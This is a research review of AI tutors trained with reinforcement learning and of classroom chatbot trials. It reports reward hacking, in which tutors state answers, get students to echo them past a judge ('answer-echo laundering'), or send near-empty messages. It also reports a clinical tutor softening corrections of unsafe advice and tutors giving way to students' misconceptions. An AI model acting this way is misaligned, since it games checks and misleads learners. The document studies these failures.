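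Simulated students make this kind of training practical because they can be tested much faster than real pupils. In a typical EDUARDO run, the tutor holds about 25,600 conversations in 10 to 12 hours, and the simulated student attempts a test problem 16 times after each conversation.

### The assistance dilemma

Companies train chatbots to be helpful straight away, so a chatbot asked about a homework problem tends to solve it, whereas a good tutor often holds back. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), which introduced EDUARDO, takes its title from a problem that Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven (one of Lynnette's developers) described in 2007. A student who gets too little help stays stuck, but if the tutor helps too much, it does the work and the student learns nothing.

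How much a tutor should help also depends on timing. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) summarises research finding that students learn most at impasses, the points where they don't know what to do next, and that a tutor's explanation works better after an impasse than before it. Confusion can help students who resolve it, but is harmful when it lasts long enough to become frustration or boredom, so a tutor that refuses all help can fail as badly as one that answers everything.

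### TutorRL: when stating the answer pays

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor another, Llama-3.1-8B. They used maths problems that the student model solved between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. Each conversation lasted up to 16 messages. The student model then wrote eight complete solutions to the same problem, with the conversation still in its context.

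The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

Here r_sol is the share of the eight solutions that were correct. The second term penalises bad teaching. A third language model judged whether the tutor had given the answer away or talked too much, and r_ped was 1 if every judgement was favourable and 0 otherwise. If any judgement was unfavourable, the reward fell by λ, a number the researchers chose.

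Suppose a student gets 90% of solutions right after the tutor states the answer and 60% after the tutor only asks questions. Without a penalty, the tutor's reward is 0.90 for stating the answer and 0.60 for asking questions. A penalty of 0.75 for stating the answer cuts that reward to 0.15, which makes asking questions the better choice. But if the problem is so hard that the student gets only 10% right after questions, stating the answer has the higher reward again, 0.15 to 0.10, so the penalty is least effective on the problems where the student most needs teaching.

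The table shows results on 500 problems kept out of training. The middle column is the rise in the student's success rate.

| Penalty λ | Rise in success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

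Without a penalty, the tutor gave the answer away in nine conversations out of ten and had the best results. This is a simple form of reward exploitation, because a student who can see the answer can score well by copying it. The penalty greatly reduced how often the tutor gave answers away, but it did so more often with a penalty of 1.0 than with 0.75, so chance differences between training runs probably matter too.

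Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried giving every rejected conversation the same negative reward, however well the student did afterwards. Under this rule, giving away the answer can never earn the tutor more reward than guiding the student, even on the hardest problems. The resulting tutor gave away answers in only 5.3% of conversations, but it raised the student's success by 12.6 points, barely more than the untrained model did.

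One conversation that the paper presents as good teaching shows how hard this is to judge. In the math problem, a student presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and gets 9, and the task is to find what the squaring key would have given. The original number was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor gives the wrong answer, 81, while claiming not to give the answer away, and then asks for the answer. The simulated student says 81, and the tutor congratulates it on working this out alone.

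### EDUARDO: a new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed because, if the student can see the tutor's solution while solving the same problem, the reward and the penalty conflict and have to be balanced. They redesigned the test so that a stated answer would be less useful.

For each problem, they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write a variant with different numbers or a different story but the same method. One problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. Its variant asks the same about 34,034, where the answer is 50. They produced 8,671 such pairs. Training then works as follows:

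1. The student, again Llama-3.1-8B, attempts the variant 16 times without help. The share of correct attempts is the pre-test score. The tutor never sees it.
2. The tutor and student discuss the original problem. The tutor doesn't get the answer and has to work it out.
3. The software replaces every message from the tutor with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's own messages in place.
4. The student attempts the variant another 16 times, with only this edited conversation in view. The share correct is the post-test score.
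5. A judge model checks the original conversation against two rules, called gates.
6. The software calculates the reward and adjusts the tutor.

If the student improves, Δ is the normalised gain. If not, it is just the difference between the two scores. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \Delta \cdot \gamma & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta > 0 \\ \Delta & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta \le 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if either gate fails} \end{cases}$$

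The factor γ, which discourages lectures, is 1 for tutors that keep their messages and private reasoning within a set length and smaller for those that go over it.

Suppose the student gets 3 of 16 attempts right before the conversation and 9 of 16 after it. The gain is (0.5625 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875), or about 0.46, and a concise tutor that passes both gates receives that as its reward. A tutor that hands over the solution receives −0.2, however much the student improves. This resembles TutorRL's fixed penalty for rejected conversations, combined with a harder test.

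The first gate requires the tutor to be correct. A tutor fails it by saying something false, confirming a wrong step or leaving a student's mistake uncorrected at the end. The second gate forbids handing over the solution. A tutor fails it by stating the answer before the student has written it, naming the key method before the student has tried anything, or laying out the whole solution and leaving only arithmetic. A hint phrased as a question can also fail. For example, "What do you get when you factor out x?" hands over the solution if factoring out x was the step the student needed to find.

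Even when the tutor's words are hidden, the student can copy them into its own messages, which stay visible. During development, Macina and colleagues found tutors stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which they call "answer-echo laundering". The correctness gate therefore also rejects a tutor that asks the student to repeat what the tutor supplied. Other tutors sent messages with almost no content and were still rewarded, because the student improved just by working on the problem.

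The stricter definition of a handover changes the figures a lot. When Macina and colleagues tested TutorRL themselves, it handed over the solution in 83% of conversations, while the untrained model it came from did so in 93%. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had measured a rate of 29% for that untrained model. The two papers also used different instructions and judge models, so their handover rates can't be compared with each other.

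### The same gain with or without teaching

To find out what each part of the training method did, Macina and colleagues trained versions of a small model (4 billion parameters), leaving out a different part each time. They tested each version on 494 new problems. The last column comes from a separate test in which a scoring model compared the tutor's replies with human teachers' replies at the same point in a conversation.

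| Version | Simulated gain | Solution handed over | Replies preferred to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Without the transfer test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The simulated gains are practically identical, given a margin of error of about 0.04 on each, but the version without gates gave the student the solution about twice as often as the full recipe. The 13% is unreliable because more than a quarter of that version's messages reached the student empty and so couldn't reveal the solution.

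Macina and colleagues conclude that a learning-gain reward does not by itself distinguish guiding a student from telling them the answer. This is because the tutor holds 16 conversations for each problem, and the algorithm makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did in those that scored above the group's average. If telling and guiding both produce an average gain of 0.24, the algorithm favours neither, and a model that already tends to give answers will go on giving them. With the gates, telling receives −0.2 instead of 0.24, a large enough difference to affect training.

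The experiment can't show whether training without the gates made the tutor tell students more or left its existing tendency to do so unchanged. The obvious comparison is with the untrained model, but 70% of that model's messages were empty because it ran out of space while reasoning.

The transfer test also seems to have reduced telling. The version without it still had both gates but handed over the solution in 47% of conversations, compared with 31% for the full recipe. If the student is tested on the original problem again, an answer that gets past the judge greatly increases the tutor's reward. It doesn't help on a transfer problem, since knowing the answer for 85,085 doesn't give the student the answer for 34,034. The gates therefore probably work better when the test rewards the tutor less for getting round them.

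Even 31% is high for a tutor that loses reward whenever the judge detects that it gave away a solution. This may be partly because the judge used in testing was stricter than the one used in training, or simply different, and detected cases that the training judge missed. Larger models did better. The 27-billion-parameter version of EDUARDO gave away solutions in 9% of conversations, the same as before training, while its simulated gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

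The main doubt about the conclusion is whether it applies to human learners. A language model can use a worked solution in its notes as a pattern for the next problem, whether it derived the solution or copied it. That difference often matters for people, and real students who get answers on demand can end up worse at working alone. A delayed test of real students might therefore distinguish teaching from giving answers, which the simulated test could not do. The result is strong evidence against relying on this simulated gain, but weaker evidence about learning gain in general.

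### More questions and no independent work

Macina and colleagues then looked at how training had changed the 27-billion-parameter model's teaching. They gave it 100 situations from real tutoring transcripts, with a different language model as the student, and had a judge sort its messages into 13 kinds of teaching move.

| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
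| Asking the student to justify something | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Encouragement | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Assigning independent work | Not reported | 0.0% |

The gates reduce how often the tutor explains and supplies answers. Requests for justification increase even though they aren't part of the reward. In one example, a student has to decide which of two sequences is arithmetic. The untrained model explains that Katie's sequence adds 2 each time while Tom's multiplies by 2. EDUARDO asks what the key difference is, and the student explains it. Only the student's words carry over to the test, so a tutor can get a higher reward by having the student write down reasoning that will be useful later.

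Macina and colleagues describe this as a discovery by the optimiser, but the tutor's training instructions contained some hints. They included the advice that students remember best what they "put into their own words", and that the student should make the decisions as well as do the calculations. The strict handover gate also makes asking for reasons one of the safest things a tutor can do. The experiment doesn't separate these influences from the effect of the test.

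Independent work disappeared for a different reason. Good tutors gradually withdraw help as a student improves, which teachers call fading. *Representation Learning to Study Temporal Dynamics in Tutorial Scaffolding* (2026) describes fading as a process that spans problems, but each of EDUARDO's training conversations covers one problem and ends with one test. Setting the student a problem to try alone uses up messages, and the main benefit, a student who needs less help next week, would come after the reward has been calculated. That benefit never occurs in training, because the student starts afresh in every conversation.

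Because the tutor is absent from the post-test, the test offers some protection against dependence, where a student performs well only with the tutor's help. But it comes immediately after the lesson, covers a nearly identical problem and lets the simulated student consult everything it wrote during the lesson, so it is closer to an open-book exercise than to an exam a month later. A real student could learn to answer a long series of well-chosen questions without learning to ask those questions alone. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) warns that relying too much on automated help can lead to learned helplessness, in which students stop trying to manage without it.

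EDUARDO is not rewarded when students come back, so its training does not encourage it to make them dependent. The training also does not reward it for preventing dependence. One remedy would be to extend each training conversation over several problems and give more reward when the student solves later ones with less help. Training would then reward fading, the gradual withdrawal of help. Designers can also build fading into the tutor directly, as in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026), whose tutor increases and withdraws help according to what the learner does.

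### A clinical tutor that gave away the diagnosis

Tutoring models can learn to give away answers in subjects other than maths. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to lead groups of simulated medical students through a patient's case by asking questions. In early experiments, the reward depended heavily on whether the group reached the right diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal it early. The students then had little reason to examine the evidence or discuss other possible diagnoses.

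He and colleagues responded by scoring the teaching as well as the outcome. In the final version, a judge model checks whether the tutor has asked the group an open question and whether it has assessed each student's reasoning accurately. A tutor that only names the right disease scores badly on teaching. Unlike EDUARDO's solution, this one rewards ways of teaching that the designers chose in advance, and a tutor could learn to satisfy the judge without helping anyone.

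He and colleagues also tried rewarding friendliness early on, which caused a more dangerous problem. The tutor sometimes softened or avoided corrections after a student had proposed something unsafe. Friendliness is closer to an engagement objective than to a learning one, and here it conflicted with correcting students. The final reward includes a penalty of −15 for serious medical errors, unsafe advice or badly formatted output, which friendliness cannot offset. The tutor incurred this penalty in 8–12% of early training conversations and in fewer than 2% later on.

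The paper doesn't report how often the tutor revealed diagnoses early, or how much the new reward reduced this. In a study with 200 real medical students, the finished tutor got an average rating of 8.61 out of 10, slightly above the 8.42 for OpenAI's o3. The students gave these ratings after a short session, and the study did not test what they had learned.

### How realistic is the simulated student?

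Neither ETH tutor taught real students in these experiments, so the results depend on how well a language model stands in for a student. The simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, is a fixed model that retains nothing after a conversation ends. EDUARDO doesn't prompt it to act confused, so its mistakes are real, but they are still a language model's mistakes, and a tutor trained on one model may learn to correct that model's particular errors.

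Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated students respond to what a tutor says. They gave language models a wrong answer produced by a known misconception, such as adding the numerators and denominators of two fractions separately, and told them to play the student who had written it. The models then received feedback about that misconception, received feedback about a different one, or were told only that the answer was wrong.

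A real student should benefit most from relevant feedback. Llama-3.1-8B switched to the right answer 73% of the time after relevant feedback, 68% after irrelevant feedback and 59% after being told only that its answer was wrong. Most of the larger models switched more than 90% of the time regardless of the feedback. They seemed to be solving the problem again instead of correcting a misunderstanding.

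If EDUARDO's student behaves the same way, a tutor has little to gain from finding out why a student is wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because the models in that study were role-playing, while EDUARDO's student makes its own mistakes on problems it usually can't solve. Do and colleagues partly fixed the fault by training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of students who changed their minds only for good reasons, which increased the advantage of relevant feedback by about 45 percentage points on the same kind of problems.

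Simulated students also tend to make different mistakes from real ones. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared them with middle-school pupils in real online maths lessons. When a pupil had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a prompt closely based on TutorRL's made the same error only about 2% of the time. Models trained on real lessons did so 5–8% of the time. Predicting a pupil's exact mistake is hard, but the prompted models also gave correct answers more often than real pupils did. Scarlatos and colleagues warn that tutors trained on unrepresentative simulated students could turn out worse, and recommend testing the tutors with real students before wide use.

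Macina and colleagues also tested EDUARDO with other student models, other judges and excerpts from real lessons, with mostly good results. On one collection of lessons, a scoring model rated the largest version's replies above the human teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. On another, the figure fell slightly, from 84% to 82%. These tests make it less likely that EDUARDO only learned the quirks of one simulated student, but they measure the quality of its replies rather than how much anyone learned from them.

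Results for Google's tutoring model, LearnLM, suggest that ranking tutors by a simulated student's gains might mislead. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tests, LearnLM 2.0 raised the simulated student's success by only 4.3 percentage points, less than an untrained Qwen model did. But *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that British pupils helped by LearnLM got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped by human tutors alone. The margins of error overlap, human tutors checked LearnLM's messages, and the two studies may have used different versions of the model. Even with these caveats, LearnLM did better with pupils than one would expect from its simulated score alone.

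Macina and colleagues trained each version in EDUARDO's ablation only once, at the smallest model size, so a run from another random starting point might give different handover rates. The close agreement between the simulated gains is less likely to be due to chance, because other tutors they tested showed a similar pattern. Qwen3-14B handed over the solution in 98% of conversations before training and 32% afterwards, while its simulated gain rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. Many of its conversations before training were cut short, which may have lowered the first gain.

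The simulated student also has no motivation. *StudentSim* (2026) summarises teachers' opinions that language models playing students are too attentive and emotionally flat. EDUARDO's student never gets bored, dreads a lesson or closes the app. In terms of the earlier diagrams, no path leads from the tutor's messages through motivation to the test score, so the tutor has no incentive to influence what the student wants with tactics such as flattery, guilt or streaks.

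The training therefore can neither teach a tutor to manipulate what a learner wants nor detect a tutor that does. EDUARDO seldom encourages students because its starting model seldom did and the reward didn't favour encouragement. Real pupils might be stimulated or exhausted by a tutor that keeps asking them to justify themselves and rarely encourages them. If a company went on to train the tutor on real pupils' test results, the tutor could raise its reward by influencing what pupils want, because real pupils can stop practising when they no longer want to.

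## Chatbot tutors in Turkey and Maryland: help that replaces learning

EDUARDO's simulated student never copies an answer to save effort, but real students can. In a Turkish high school, students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved more problems than students without one, then did worse on an exam they took alone. At the University of Maryland, students whose courses included a chatbot got lower grades, but few of them used it, which makes the result much harder to explain.

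### The Turkish trial

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at one school in autumn 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's maths. A session had three parts:

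1. The teacher reviewed a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved an example on the board.
2. Students worked through practice problems, with help that depended on their group.
3. Students took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem used much the same concept as one of the practice problems.

Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups:

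- The textbook group practised with course books and notes, and had no laptops.
- The GPT Base group also had a chat program resembling ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its hidden instructions contained the current problem and told it to act as a tutor.
- The GPT Tutor group had the same program with longer instructions. These included correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told the model to give hints without giving the answer.

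The table shows average scores. For the chatbot groups, it adds the estimated effect of the chatbot to the textbook group's average.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, both in relative terms. The exam loss was about 0.2 SD (95% range 0.04 to 0.35), which is a large effect by Kraft's benchmarks.

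### How correct practice can hide lost practice

A practice score counts a student's correct answers, whether the student or the chatbot worked them out. The textbook group did slightly better on the exam than in practice, while the GPT Tutor group's exam score was half its practice score. A company that rewarded its software for correct practice answers would have ranked GPT Tutor first and textbooks last, although the two groups did equally well on the exam. Cognitive Tutor avoids part of this problem because its mastery estimate counts a hint request as an error.

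The practice period was also the students' chance to learn the method. Students who spend ten minutes working out how many committees of three a class can form practise combinatorics, even if they get the wrong result. They miss that practice if they ask for the answer and copy it, and the most common message in the GPT Base group was "What is the answer?"

The chatbot's answers were often wrong, so another possible explanation for the lower exam scores is that it misled students. The researchers asked GPT Base the same question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51% of the time, and most of its mistakes were in reasoning rather than arithmetic.

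To separate the two explanations, Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which GPT Base made many mistakes with problems on which it made few. Its mistakes greatly reduced students' practice scores but had little effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. They estimated that GPT Base would have lowered exam scores by 3.5 percentage points even on problems it always solved correctly, which is about two-thirds of the average loss. The estimate's margin of error is about 5 points, so it is inconclusive. Still, the results fit copying better than learning wrong methods, because a student who copies an answer without following the reasoning loses the same practice whether the answer is right or wrong.

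Each exam came at the end of the same session, so the trial doesn't show whether students in the GPT Base group caught up later, for instance when revising for finals.

### What the guarded version achieved

GPT Tutor prevented most or all of the loss but did not improve exam scores. Its estimated effect was −0.01 SD, with a 95% range from −0.11 to 0.08, so even a modest benefit is unlikely.

Students using GPT Tutor scored much higher in practice than those using GPT Base, mostly because teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions, which made it more accurate. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, it would have raised practice scores by 36 points, about the same as GPT Tutor's 34. There is little sign that GPT Tutor's hints taught students more.

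Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor both had the solutions and withheld them, so the trial can't show directly which change prevented the harm. Withholding the solutions was probably more important, since wrong answers seem to have done little harm to exam scores. The researchers used only written instructions to make GPT Tutor withhold solutions, whereas TutorRL and EDUARDO use training to discourage a model from giving answers.

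In the trial, GPT Base made it harder for students to learn, but GPT Tutor did not. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the lead researchers' business school, summarised the trial as showing this effect for generative AI as a whole. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised unaided test scores, so it does not always reduce learning.

The timing of help may explain some of the difference between tutors. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a 2026 study of Numi, an AI tutor that takes students through a solution one step at a time right after they make a mistake. Students without Numi could see a worked example instead. The researchers think Numi helped because students can easily skim a worked example without finding out what they did wrong.

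### Students did not notice the loss

At the end of each session, Bastani and colleagues asked students about their experience. Students in the GPT Base group did worse on the exam than the textbook group but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students in the GPT Tutor group did no better than the textbook group but thought they had done significantly better. Anyone relying on a satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the harm from GPT Base and credited GPT Tutor with a benefit it did not produce.

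Help that makes work go smoothly can make people overconfident about what they know. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) traces this effect to memory research from the 1990s. A student who hands in a page of correct solutions has some reason to feel confident.

Practice scores could have misled teachers too. Both chatbots made scores more equal during practice, so weaker students seemed to be catching up. On the exam, the chatbot groups' scores were about as unequal as the textbook group's.

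### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland built its chatbot into the website students use for their courses. Provost Jennifer King Rice asked Jing Liu, who led the study of Goblins, to test it before the university offered it to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), which Rice co-authored, reports the results.

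The trial took place in autumn 2025 and included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, in subjects from English to biology. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added the chatbot to their courses. It ran on GPT-4o and, before answering, searched course materials the instructor had selected. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students towards the answer.

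The researchers randomly assigned instructors within groups that taught the same or similar courses. The table shows the estimated effects of having the chatbot in a course, based only on sections of the same course.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 |
| Pages viewed on the course site | −0.37 |

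A loss of 0.37 SD would move an average student from the 50th to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, including those that were only similar, the estimated loss in grades was 0.29 SD and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The October abstract gives only the larger figure, while another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, gives both. One reason to prefer the comparison within courses is that grading standards may differ between courses. It is also close to the original plan, described in the University of Maryland's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*, to compare sections of large courses that had at least two instructors.

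The chatbot did not raise homework scores either, although direct answers should help most with homework. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation college students as for other students.

### Engagement with the tutor and with the course

The trial measured both how much students used the chatbot and how much they took part in the course. A company that sells a chatbot would normally track only the first. If students ask the chatbot questions instead of posting them on the class discussion board, chatbot use rises but class discussion falls.

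Some of the fall in activity on the course site could be harmless, since a student who asks the chatbot when an essay is due doesn't need to open the page that lists deadlines. Liu and colleagues expected some substitution of this kind. They were more concerned about the fall in participation, measured by discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments. A student who skips a quiz loses practice that an answer about a deadline doesn't replace.

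Contact with instructors may have fallen too. In courses with the chatbot, students who used it were more likely than non-users to report that they asked their instructor fewer questions about the material and sent fewer messages. Students chose whether to use the chatbot, so this may partly reflect existing differences between users and non-users.

When students did use the chatbot, about 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11% were for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The blogger L O L G O P (2026), in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, gives the total as 3,460 requests. These shares are weaker evidence of laziness than the blogger suggests, because the largest category combines requests to explain a concept with requests for the answer to a specific question.

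### Could so little use do so much harm?

Only about 15% of students with access used the chatbot, and about 40% of those had just one session. Bartanen, an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that such light use can't plausibly have produced such large effects. Bartanen would have expected no measurable effect.

The arithmetic supports this objection. If the chatbot affected only the 15% of students who used it, they would have had to lose about 2.5 SD each to lower the average by 0.37 SD. A loss that large would move an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. Their participation would have had to fall by 6 SD, which is hardly possible.

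Bartanen also objects to calling the chatbot a tutor, because only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues accept this limit and write that their findings apply to the chatbot as the university introduced it, not to one that guides students more carefully.

Liu and colleagues address the puzzle of low use by pointing to the wider spread of AI in the university and in society. According to L O L G O P's account of the paper, grades fell even among students who never opened the chatbot, perhaps because its presence made AI seem more expected or more acceptable. Students may then have turned to ChatGPT or another outside program. If so, the trial measured the effect of appearing to endorse AI, which is useful for a university to know, but it provides little evidence about how well this chatbot teaches.

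The groups of instructors may also have differed by chance. Instructors decide how strictly to mark and how many quizzes and discussions to set online, so a few strict markers or course sites with few activities could lower a group's grades and recorded participation. Comparing sections of the same course doesn't remove this problem, because they still have different instructors. Statistical tests can allow for such differences, but with only 30 instructors they are less reliable than the 2,379 students might suggest.

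The Maryland trial is therefore weak evidence that using a chatbot reduces learning. The Turkish trial is much stronger evidence, because its students used the chatbots during supervised practice and then took an exam on problems that matched the practice. Maryland's results suggest that a university shouldn't expect better grades just from adding a chatbot to its courses.

### Why training on approval favours answers

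Companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

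where r is the score of each reply. The company then trains the chatbot to write replies with high scores.

Suppose A is a complete solution to a homework problem and B is a question that would help the student find the solution. If 70% of people prefer A, its score will be about 0.85 higher than B's, and training will make the chatbot more likely to give solutions. The formula does not account for whether the student can solve the next problem.

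Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, argue that this kind of training suits education badly, because learners often prefer convenience to the effort that would teach them. A company could avoid this by asking experienced teachers to compare the replies, or by testing students later and rewarding the replies that helped. But most users of a general chatbot want a job done, and for them the complete answer is usually the better reply. A school that adopts the same model gets a tutor that tends to give complete answers, as the Turkish students did with GPT Base.

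Student ratings can't easily correct the habit, because students may not notice when help has replaced learning. Ratings measure approval rather than engagement, but the same replies can increase both, since people tend to return to a program that quickly gives them what they asked for.

### Reflecting before a hint

Choi and colleagues tested whether students would accept a tutor that made them think first. The students were taking an online Python course in a data science master's programme at the University of Michigan. When their code failed, they could click a button to get a hint from GPT-4 and rate the hint as helpful or unhelpful.

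In the first trial, 33 students used the hints. Some saw a question about their work, such as which step they were stuck on, before each hint. Others saw a question after the hint, and the rest saw none. Answering was optional. Students who saw the question first rated 54% of hints as helpful, compared with 61% for those who saw no question, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Students who saw the question first answered it more often than those who saw it afterwards, and gave more thoughtful answers. Most answers written after a hint just commented on the hint.

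A second trial, with 64 students, compared two questions that came before the hint. One asked students only what the bug might be. The other also asked how the bug affected the program and how they might fix it. Students who got the longer question suggested a fix more often and rated significantly fewer hints as helpful.

The extra effort may have made students less satisfied, but two features of the second trial weaken that conclusion. The researchers passed students' answers to GPT-4 when it wrote the hints, so the two groups may have received different hints. The statistical test also treated 381 ratings as independent, although they came from at most 64 people. One frequent user who disliked the hints could have affected the result a lot.

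Neither trial showed that reflection improved learning. Students' next submissions were about equally likely to be correct with any of the questions or with none, and almost everyone eventually got full marks on the assignments. Neither trial tested students later without hints. Choi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which reflection improved delayed test scores, including one where a language model guided the reflection and students took the test two weeks later. If reflection has the same effect with programming hints, a company that tuned its tutor on ratings would remove the reflection questions and lower students' later test scores without noticing.

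### Tutors that give way to wrong answers

Training on approval can also teach a chatbot to agree with its users too readily, which is called sycophancy. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model overly agreeable. Sycophancy is especially serious in a tutor, because students often can't tell when the tutor has agreed with a mistake.

Kasneci and Kasneci tested for sycophancy with 360 misconceptions in six subjects. They wrote and checked the misconceptions with language models. In each scripted conversation, a student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student presses the tutor to agree, and the tutor replies again. The tutor fails if its second reply endorses the misconception or blurs the correction, but not for being warm or tactful.

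| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 failures | Claude Sonnet 4.5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Authority ("my notes say I'm right") | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings ("please don't tell me I'm wrong") | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced terms used out of context | 7.7% | 17.9% |

In an example of the last kind, a beginner in physics defends a mistake about force by bringing in relativity. Overall, each model failed about 14% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates are out of date, but they show that two models with the same overall failure rate can have quite different weaknesses.

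Even deciding what counts as giving way was difficult. The two models also served as judges, and GPT-5.2 found no failures in its own replies, while Claude found failures in 14.1% of them. The researchers settled the judges' 530 disagreements about both tutors and counted 520 as failures. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and rejected ten. If that proportion held for all such replies, the overall failure rate would be about 23%. These figures depend heavily on where the researchers drew the line between being tactful and giving way.

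Kasneci and Kasneci discuss the objection that strong correction can discourage some students, so a softer reply may teach better. They agree that tact has a place, as long as the tutor still corrects the mistake. It is risky to reward friendliness without checking that the tutor still does so, as He and colleagues found when their clinical tutor began to soften its corrections of unsafe advice. Their experiment used scripted students, who had no beliefs to change, so it doesn't show how often a real student would leave such a conversation with a misconception.

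### Three kinds of dependence

Students can come to depend on a chatbot in several ways. They may never develop a skill because the chatbot did the work that would have built it. They may misjudge what they know and see no reason to practise. They may also get into the habit of asking before they try.

Students took the Turkish exam without help, so it showed directly that they hadn't learned the skill. Choi and colleagues cite a similar result in programming from a 2023 study by Pankiewicz and Baker. Once the AI hints stopped, students who had received them were less likely than others to succeed on their first attempt. Maryland's course grades are a less direct measure because they can include homework that students did with help.

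To detect whether students misjudge their own learning, researchers have to compare what students think they have learned with what they can do. The Turkish trial did this with its surveys and exam. Kasneci and Kasneci measured tutors' replies that might make students overconfident, but did not measure the students themselves. The ratings in the Michigan course measured only whether students liked the hints.

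There is much less evidence about habits. The Turkish logs show that students often asked for answers, but they cover only four sessions. Maryland's logs cover a whole term. Many students there tried the chatbot once and left, so they hadn't formed a habit of using it, though they may have been using another chatbot. In Michigan's first trial, students who saw no reflection question requested more hints on average, but the difference could be due to chance, and the software allowed only three hints per question.

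Researchers could measure the habit of asking for help first by giving students an optional chatbot for a term and recording how long they work on each problem before using it. They could then remove the chatbot and see whether students still start problems on their own. Students whose tutor gives good hints might do well on an exam like the Turkish one but badly on this test, because they may still be used to asking first even when they can solve a problem alone.

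## When motivating a learner becomes manipulation

Good teachers often change what their pupils want. A pupil who starts the year indifferent to chemistry may end it asking for a chemistry set, and most parents would be pleased. Aristotle argued that moral education should shape people's desires through habit. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that modern institutions still deliberately try to develop values such as fairness and tolerance. Motivating a learner is therefore not manipulative merely because it changes what the learner wants.

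### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that definitions of manipulation use:

- Incentive: influencing the person would raise the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect some outcome. This doesn't imply that it has a mind. The point is to separate systematic influence from accidents.
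- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: on one definition, the person would have been better off overall without the system's action.

Carroll and colleagues don't combine incentives, intent, covertness and harm into one definition, because each has problems. A system may never learn to act on an incentive, and it can influence people without having one. Intent is hard to measure. One test they describe requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it, but researchers can't easily check what a chatbot foresaw. Covertness is a matter of degree, since people may know that an algorithm is choosing their lessons but not how it chooses. Harm requires a judgement about which changes are good for people.

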